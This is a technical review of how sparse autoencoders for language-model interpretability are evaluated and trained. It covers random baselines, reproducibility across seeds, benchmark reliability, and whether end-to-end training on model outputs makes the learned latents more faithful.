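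The *sparse probing* test picks the latents most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and checks how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from them. Guessing scores 50%. The *causal editing* test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one word to another. A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

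These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained (%) | Probing with one latent (%) | Probing with five latents (%) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85 | 72 | 85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 79 | 66 | 72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 57 | 69 | 80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 48 | 64 | 73 | 0.64 |

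Interpretability scores were also close. A language model described each latent from examples and then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the partly random SAEs as matching the trained ones. No single partly random version in the table comes close to the trained SAEs on every test. Across their settings, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Some of the near-ties are also uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, nearly all the editing scores lay between 0.48 and 0.54, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

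The SAE whose decoder stayed near its starting point is also less random than it sounds, because each latent could still have learned a good deal about a feature. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The versions with a fixed decoder could still learn an encoder, and those with a fixed encoder could still learn a decoder.

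An SAE with random decoder directions should do badly on a test of whether latents match the model's features, but when probed with one latent it scored only three percentage points below a fully trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate with a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend that papers on new designs report the same comparisons.

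### Autoencoders for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations of randomised language models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time.

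A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones. Descriptions for the control were far less accurate. Variance explained and cosine similarity were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Loss recovered couldn't distinguish them either, because a randomised model predicts text very poorly whether or not the SAE's reconstruction is spliced in.

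The likely reason is that a model with random weights still processes each token consistently. If "cat" always enters as the same vector, some trace of it survives in the activations, and a latent that responds only to "cat" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many tokens each latent responded to. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but in randomised models they still responded to only one or a few.

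A latent for "cat" in a randomised model correctly reflects information in the activation. But a good description of a latent and a good reconstruction can both come entirely from regularities in the text, so they aren't evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If each model had one correct dictionary and SAEs found it, two SAEs with different random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a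 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while using more latents or more active latents reduced it. The two changes that reduced overlap normally improve reconstruction, so a better score can come with a less reproducible dictionary.

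Many of the unshared latents looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So each run may find a different sample of real features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

Comparisons between SAEs can also look better than they should if the SAEs share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers.

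### Reconstruction settles first

Runs disagree partly because training stops too early. After 5% of training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed this over a much longer run, using a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The SAE's reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Similarity here is the cosine between each latent and the closest latent in the other dictionary, averaged over latents.

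Such averages need a baseline, because even a random dictionary contains a fairly close match for most directions if it is large enough. Here the random baseline was about 0.30. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Liu also found that a common method for reviving unused latents raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level reached without the method. If measured only at epoch 10, these dictionaries would have looked almost identical.

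The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small random fractions of a 500-million-token dataset with one trained on all of it. With 5 million tokens, loss recovered was only modestly lower than with the full set. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the full-data SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Interpretability scores didn't rise consistently with more data, so they didn't show that the dictionary was still changing.

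Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries would eventually agree as the data grew if several conditions hold, including that the training objective has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. The example with (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how this condition can fail, and then more data of the same kind would not ensure that the dictionaries agree.

### The same subspace with different axes

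In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't require the encoder directions to match.

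More training helped only up to a point. At 10 billion tokens, the unstable share had levelled off at about 8%. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased variance explained from 86% to 90% but cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible, with 76–81% of latents stable and almost none unstable, although they explained less variance. (In some models, massive activations are a further cause of disagreement about the top-ranked latents.)

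The unstable latents also mattered less. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones and were more likely to respond to word fragments. To compare the two groups fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, but deleting the stable latents still did much more harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and this part was much the same from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learn the same subspace but different axes within it, as the two dictionaries for the plane did. They showed that this can happen using 100 artificial features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the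 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the effective size of the shared subspace is, by their measure, 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it does very little to narrow down the feature's direction. They note that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Reproducibility across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. But a latent that reappears can still be wrong, since the SAEs from every seed may blend the same two features if those features always occur together.

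### Do the effects of latents add up?

A more direct approach is to change latents inside the model and measure how its output changes. Explanations built from several latents usually assume that their effects add up, but this can fail because the later layers aren't linear. Removing either of two latents alone might lower the score of the right verb by 1, while removing both could lower it by 5 if each compensates for the loss of the other.

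Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this happens. For each prompt they took the 16 strongest latents, removed 384 different subsets of them from the activation, and recorded a behaviour such as the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They fitted a formula that adds up the latents' individual effects, then tested it on subsets not used in the fitting. At the main layers they studied in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the formula typically left only 2–8% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. At early layers it often left 10–30% unexplained.

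Ma and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction predicts that latents' effects will add up, comparing six SAEs at the same site in Gemma 3 1B. They measured how often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong, and how far the subset it chose fell short of the best one. Across three behaviours, the rank correlation of FVU with these two errors ranged from −0.11 to 0.03, so reconstruction error on a prompt barely predicts whether the latents' effects will add up there. But they left the SAE error in the activation throughout, which gave it little chance to affect the results, so the finding doesn't mean that a large error is harmless when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

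The same study contains some of the better evidence for SAEs. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. If only the subspace mattered, the mixtures' effects would have been just as additive as the latents' effects. The SAE's own latents had more additive effects in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, the additive model failed to explain 2% of the variation with the SAE's latents and 12% with the mixtures. The SAE's axes therefore reflect, to some extent, how the later layers use the subspace. Random mixtures are a weak comparison, though, and a harder test would use latents from an SAE trained with a different seed.

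The effects of steering are less additive than the effects of removal. Ma and colleagues added different combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%.

### Interpretable latents are not always useful ones

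For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a latent's description predicted its activity. They scored steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

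The interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active latents and disappeared in those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability fell to around zero. Some of that fall may be statistical, since latents chosen for strong effects vary less than the full set. A simpler explanation for the weak correlation is that interpretability scores measure what makes a latent fire, while steering depends on what its decoder direction does to later layers. For example,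 a latent could detect legal language accurately but work poorly for steering the model to produce it.

### Better reconstruction and worse features

*SAEBench* brings many of these tests together. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, interpretability, how well latents detect concepts, and how cleanly they separate one concept from another. Across more than 200 SAEs of seven designs trained for the benchmark, better sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably come with better results on the other measures.

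*Feature absorption* can improve an SAE's score while making its latents less accurate. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate SAE would activate both a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent on the word "pig". If the SAE builds the mammal direction into the "pig" latent, it can leave the "mammal" latent off. The reconstruction stays the same and the code becomes sparser, so the score improves. But the "mammal" latent now means "mammal, except pigs", and anyone who used it to detect mammals would miss pigs.

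Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent this by training nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general latents to stay general. They did slightly worse than other designs on sparsity and reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures.

That ranking is only as reliable as the five measures behind it, and David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* casts doubt on two of them. Both involve deleting the latents linked to one concept and checking that classifiers for other concepts still work. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) tests whether the deletion removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

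When these tests deleted 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also used artificial data with known features to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the true features. At SCR's standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features.

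Sparse probing did better, as its scores generally rose when the SAEs' features matched the true features more closely. However, most of the trained SAEs scored above 99% on the easiest tasks, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of the original five. Interpretability scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features.

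Small differences between SAEs are especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Probing can be a reasonable way to rank trained SAEs, but a good probing score doesn't prove that an SAE found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on one version of the test.

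### What an imperfect autoencoder can still offer

Features may be harder to recover from artificial data than from real activations in some ways and easier in others. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery more difficult, because the features in their data occur independently. But they put about 20 active features into 100 dimensions, so reading off one feature of size 1 would pick up interference of about 0.44 from the other 19. The interference would be about 0.26 in Gemma 2 2B if it had 160 active features in random directions. Nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma, or whether their directions resemble random ones.

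Results also depend on the artificial data. On a more structured set, where some features occur only if a more general one does, Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 95% of the variance, and the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with their closest latents. BatchTopK explained 89%, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. A recovery rate of 7–9% shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing most of the true features, but it isn't an estimate of how many features SAEs find in language models.

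An SAE can be useful without a complete dictionary. Someone who wants to detect one concept or steer with one direction needs one good latent, not an accurate reconstruction, but they have to know which latents to trust. Selecting latents that recur across seeds helps, although SAEs trained from different seeds can make the same mistakes. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the features whose latents kept reappearing were also the ones that the SAEs had recovered accurately. In GPT-2, they built new SAEs with more reproducible dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

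## Does training on the model's outputs solve the problem?

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct a model's activations, and its loss doesn't measure how the reconstructions change the model's predictions. Including the model's outputs in the SAE's training loss reduces how much the model's own loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations, often by a lot. However, a small rise is then weaker evidence about the latents.

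### Training through the frozen model

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs *end to end*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Splice in the SAE's reconstruction and compute the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions.
2. Work backwards through the later layers to find how a small change in each SAE weight would change the divergence (backpropagation).
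3. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the divergence, leaving the language model's weights fixed.

The loss is

L = KL + φ ‖z‖₁

where φ ‖z‖₁ is the usual L1 penalty. Nothing in this loss rewards a reconstruction for being close to the original activation. In the approximation KL ≈ ½ εᵀGε, the slope with respect to the reconstruction is −Gε, so the pressure to correct an error depends on how strongly the later layers respond to its direction.

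Braun and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents and about 400 million tokens of web text. They picked three SAEs at layer 6 that had similar splice costs:

| Training | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents ever used | Splice cost (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (squared error) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

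The end-to-end SAE raised the model's loss by the same amount as the ordinary SAE with only 40% as many active latents. When both used about 40 active latents, splicing in the end-to-end SAE raised the loss by 0.099 nats, compared with 0.228 for the ordinary one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but a larger dictionary or twice as much training text didn't noticeably help the ordinary SAE, so extra compute alone doesn't explain the advantage.

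These results suggest that an ordinary SAE uses many of its latents to represent parts of the activation that hardly affect the next token. The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's was on average 0.17 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, as one would expect if groups of latents were dividing a single feature into fine variations.

### The same output by a different route

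A low KL divergence does guarantee something about the outputs. *FACE* (2025), a method for extracting concepts from classifiers, relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of tokens. If the KL divergence is 0.1 nats, total variation is at most 22 percentage points. A low reconstruction loss does not by itself limit total variation.

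But the guarantee covers only the end of the computation. In the toy example with activation (8, 6, 0, 1), the score gap between "are" and "is" could instead be four times the fourth coordinate plus eight times the third. The third coordinate is always zero in ordinary text, so the model never uses it, and the gap is 4. An end-to-end SAE could return (8, 6, 0.5, 0), which also gives a gap of 4 and exactly the same probabilities. The L1 penalty is even lower for this solution, because a latent with a value of 0.5 adds half as much to it as one with a value of 1. Anyone who studied that latent would wrongly conclude that the model uses the third coordinate to choose its verbs.

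Braun and colleagues anticipated this risk and found signs of it. Splicing in the end-to-end SAE increased the model's loss by the same amount as splicing in the ordinary SAE, but it moved activations much further from the original model's at every later layer. End-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Apparently, many sets of latents can produce the same outputs through different computations.

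Their variant adds a penalty for departing from the original activations at later layers:

L = KL + φ ‖z‖₁ + β / (N − l) × Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

N is the number of layers, l is the splice layer, the sum runs over the layers k after it, and β is the weight of the new term. In the toy example, the residual stream at the next layer would still contain the unwanted 0.5, so the new term would penalise it. The loss has no such term for the splice layer, so the SAE can drop parts of the activation that later layers ignore.

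The variant is nearly as efficient, needing 37 active latents instead of 28. It kept later activations about as close to the original model's as the ordinary SAE did, and its latents were similar across seeds. Automated interpretability scores showed no difference between the variant and ordinary training when the numbers of active latents were similar. So the instability came from training only to match outputs, not from using the later layers in training.

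### Is a short fine-tune enough?

End-to-end training takes a lot of computation because it runs the language model at every step. In ordinary training, researchers can run the model once up to the chosen layer, store and shuffle the activations, and reuse them for many SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that training six SAEs end to end at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much language model computation as ordinary training.

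Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error first and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

The factor α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for each batch so that both terms always have the same size. The ratio between the two losses ranged from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers, so a fixed α would have to be tuned by hand for each one.

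The fine-tuning closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the spliced and original models. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or outperformed full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. At 20 active latents, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. Here, "end-to-end" means using KL plus squared error at the SAE's own layer throughout training, which differs from both of Braun and colleagues' objectives.

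Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL alone. The loss on held-out text was almost the same, but the squared error was much worse. So here too, training on the outputs alone left the reconstruction largely undetermined, and the squared-error term kept it close to the original activation while barely worsening prediction.

### Several fixes for one error

Other fixes also work, but their benefits overlap with those of fine-tuning. Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and added a small trainable correction to its output, either a low-rank linear map or a small MLP. Each achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE. Adding the same corrections after fine-tuning brought almost no further improvement.

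Suppose splicing in the autoencoder raises the model's loss by 0.10 nats, and fine-tuning reduces that increase to 0.06. A correction with 60% of fine-tuning's effect would reduce it to 0.076 on its own. If the two methods repaired different errors, using both would reduce it to about 0.036, but Karvonen's results correspond to an increase that stays near 0.06.

The shared error also seems to be simple, because a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. A rank-2 change to the decoder can move each reconstruction only within one plane of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, although a change to the encoder can also alter which latents fire.

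Karvonen doesn't identify the error. The dominant component of the activations probably doesn't explain all of it, since removing that component before training reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by at most 11% in the Gemma models. Overconfidence is another candidate. The later layers treat a reconstruction as exact, so they may make confident predictions from information that the SAE has garbled, and a small correction could make those predictions less confident. One could test this by flattening or sharpening the spliced model's probabilities with a single constant and measuring how much of the gap closes. Whatever the cause, between half and four-fifths of the gap remained after fine-tuning, so most of the damage is harder to repair.

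### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues fine-tune the language model instead of the SAE. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices with few trainable numbers. They freeze the SAE and the original weights and train A and B to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's.

With Gemma Scope SAEs and 15 million tokens of training, the adapters closed 30–55% of the loss gap for a single SAE, with higher shares for sparser SAEs and larger models. Loss fell far more when several SAEs were in place at once. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers, which again suggests that the correction is simple. However, loss increased on 37% of tokens.

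The adapters helped less on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Original | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE | Adapted without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Adaptation recovered between a quarter and a third of the accuracy lost when the SAE was spliced in. Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation does not harm the model's general abilities when the SAE is absent. This is roughly right, although the 9B model lost 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4 on each score.

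The adapters trained to a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end SAEs, although on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than placing adapters in every layer, and much better than placing them only after the SAE.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

After the model has been changed, an explanation based on its latents may no longer apply to the original. If the adapters come only after the SAE, the SAE still reads the original model's activations, so a finding that a latent fires on legal language remains true of the original. A finding about what that latent causes may not, because it depends on the later layers, which have changed.

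For example, suppose the original model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on the fourth coordinate, which the SAE drops, and that in the training text the second coordinate tends to be high whenever the fourth is. An adapter could lower the loss by making the next layer use the second coordinate instead. The spliced model would then produce the right verb more often, and a circuit traced through it would show the second coordinate driving the choice. That circuit would be correct for the adapted model but not for the original, which uses the fourth coordinate.

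If there are also adapters before the SAE, they can change the activations it encodes, and then even the finding about when a latent fires describes the adapted model. Chen and colleagues adapt the earlier layers only when the SAE is a TopK SAE, because with other designs this could change how many latents are active.

They acknowledge that some uses of interpretability require an unaltered model, but argue that anyone who splices in an SAE is already studying a model that differs from the original, and that the adapters bring it closer. They also measured the activations after the splice, which moved slightly closer to the original model's. This is evidence against a complete change in how the model computes its outputs, but an average distance could easily miss a change that affects only one choice of verb.

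The concern matters less for a developer who plans to deploy the adapted model with its SAE in place, because the explanation describes the system in use. Fine-tuning the SAE is the safer choice for someone auditing an existing model.

### Preserving what a new readout could find

Decoder-preserving SAEs, from July 2026, protect information in the activation without using the later layers. The "decoder" in the name is a linear readout that a researcher might fit to the activations, for example to predict whether a sentence is in the past tense, and is separate from the SAE's own decoder. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different readouts.

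The method uses ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Let X be a matrix with the activations of n tokens as its rows, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. For any list y of target values, one per token, the best predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

Replacing X with the reconstructions X̂ gives a second matrix, K_X̂. The squared difference between the two matrices measures how much the best predictions change, summed over all directions y could take. The training loss combines this difference with squared error and a limit on active latents.

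Unlike squared error, the new term barely increases with a direction's size once the direction is large. Suppose nλ is 1, and two directions have squared lengths of 10,000 and 10 across the tokens. Omitting them adds 10,000 and 10 to the squared error, but only 1.00 and 0.83 to the new term, because a direction must be large enough for a readout to detect, but additional size helps little. If the only constraint were the number of directions kept, minimizing either measure would still keep the largest ones. Researchers can give extra weight to the targets they care about, and this can change which directions are kept.

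Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, with one SAE in each pair using the new term and the other omitting it. The term reduced readout distortion on held-out text by 10.6–11.4% without increasing squared error.

The guarantee applies only to readouts that are refit to the reconstructions, and the language model's own layers are not refit. Suppose an SAE swapped the third and fourth coordinates of every activation, turning (8, 6, 0, 1) into (8, 6, 1, 0). A refit readout would do just as well, because it could use the same information from its new position. A frozen layer that reads only the fourth coordinate would get zero and give "are" and "is" equal probabilities. In general, rotating the activation space doesn't change the new term, so Deshpande keeps squared error in the loss.

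Tests with the frozen model gave mixed results. On ordinary text, the KL divergence was 1–3% lower than with the matching standard SAEs. But accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a name-identification task, where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In another pair of SAEs, trained on Pythia-160M, the new term slightly lowered the scores of probes that could use only a few latents to detect a concept.

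### Other ways to weight the error

A less compute-intensive way to take the later layers into account is to work out in advance which directions they respond to. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) do this for Gemma 2 2B with the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how small changes at one layer alter the final layer. They average it over 1,000 prompts, keep the 1,536 directions with the largest average effect, and discard the other 768. An SAE trained on what remains can't lower its loss by using latents for the discarded directions.

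On SAEBench, discarding directions slightly improved the paper's own SAE design when the number of features was very tightly limited, but it didn't appear to help at looser limits. These benchmarks test concept detection, so the result isn't evidence about how much splicing an SAE into the model degrades its output.

Averaging may be part of the problem. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the method would class it as unimportant even though it changes the score every time. The matrix G avoids this because it depends on squared effects, which can't cancel. Noroozi and colleagues note that the discarded directions may still matter in particular contexts.

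ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token by its estimated effect on the prediction, so relevance to the next token guides the training. Zeng and colleagues measured the part of each activation that lies along the gradient of the next token's log-probability. In the typical reconstruction, this part was 28% longer than in the original, while the rest was 13% shorter. The SAE therefore exaggerated the part that favours the next token, which helps to explain how the loss could fall below the original model's while the KL divergence was high.

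The most encouraging results for generated text come from an easier problem. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions fine-tuned to reason at length. They kept the ordinary model's MLPs and trained a sparse transcoder beside each one to supply only what fine-tuning had changed. The loss included KL divergence, squared error at every layer, and a *bridging* term, for which they passed an activation from one model to the remaining layers of the other and penalised any change in the output. Bridging makes the transcoders less likely to compensate for one another's errors, because each must also work alongside the real layers.

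In the 7-billion-parameter model, the replacement's top token differed from the fine-tuned model's 9–14% of the time, compared with 28.5% when the ordinary MLPs ran without transcoders. Its text stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, and its answers were about the right length, from roughly 4,000 tokens on one mathematics test to 13,000 on another. A 32-billion-parameter version nearly matched its target's accuracy. Training on outputs can therefore produce sparse components that keep text coherent over long generations. But the ordinary MLPs still did most of the computation, so this isn't evidence that an SAE could replace a whole residual stream as successfully.

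### Did the latents get better?

If ordinary SAEs waste latents on unimportant directions, training on outputs should improve the latents as well as the loss. The benchmark results don't show this clearly. Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, before and after adapting the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* provides a way to judge the differences, since Chanin ran each test on the same SAE five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

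| Test | Before | After | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (best setting) | 0.448 | 0.526 | 0.031 or 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (best setting) | 0.372 | 0.412 | 0.039 or 0.083 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.016 |

Where the table gives two thresholds, they apply to different numbers of deleted latents. Chanin measured the thresholds on a different SAE for the same layer, so they are only a guide. The gain in probing is below its threshold, and the gain on each of the two deletion tests is between its two thresholds. Scores on the deletion tests could also fall as an SAE trained. Chen and colleagues' gains are therefore weak evidence of better latents.

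Karvonen's results vary with the SAE design. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs substantially improved scores on probing and RAVEL, the causal editing test, but lowered them on spurious correlation removal. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Scores rose on the two deletion tests and fell on RAVEL. ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they start with worse reconstructions and shrunken latent values.

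SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start did notably worse than the others on RAVEL, feature absorption and both deletion tests, despite a similar loss. One can discount the deletion tests, but RAVEL's main score hardly changes when the evaluation is repeated, so noise is unlikely to explain a clear drop in that score.

Karvonen suggests that the cause may be correlated training data, because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs trained only on squared error in the same comparison were trained on the same tokens in the same unshuffled order and scored better. Karvonen also tried larger batches in fine-tuning, but they made no significant difference.

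Karvonen also raises the possibility that end-to-end latents are *more* faithful and score worse on the benchmarks because of it, since a model's real features might be more entangled than the human concepts used in the tests. These results don't rule that out, but Braun and colleagues found that purely end-to-end latents change with the random seed. The model has only one set of features, and the different sets of latents can't all match it, so it is hard to believe that purely end-to-end latents are more faithful.

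### When the test becomes the target

Before anyone trained SAEs on the model's outputs, researchers already judged them by how much the model's performance dropped when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. Braun and colleagues consider the objection that training on the outputs runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

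The reply is right about behavioural fidelity. If the aim is a spliced model that predicts like the original, a low KL divergence on new text shows success, however the SAE achieved it. But the same number is weaker evidence of feature faithfulness when the SAE was trained to preserve predictions. If an SAE trained only to copy activations also preserves predictions well, one explanation is that its latents match what the later layers use. An SAE trained to preserve predictions will tend to do so whether or not its latents match.

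Training an SAE on the model's outputs can reduce the damage it does when spliced into the model, but it can also make a good splice score weaker evidence that the SAE's latents are faithful. As a made-up example, suppose that under ordinary training, 90% of SAEs with faithful latents and 30% of those with unfaithful latents pass a test that requires the damage to stay below some threshold. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that an SAE's latents are faithful to 75%. If training on outputs raises the pass rates to 95% and 85%, a pass raises that probability to only 53%.

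Braun and colleagues' experiments illustrate why some measures should stay out of the loss. At layer 6, splice cost could not distinguish their purely end-to-end SAE from the ordinary one, but activations at later layers could, because neither SAE had been trained to match them. Their improved version is trained to match them, so for that SAE a close match is no longer independent evidence. Agreement between seeds still is, because neither end-to-end objective rewards it.
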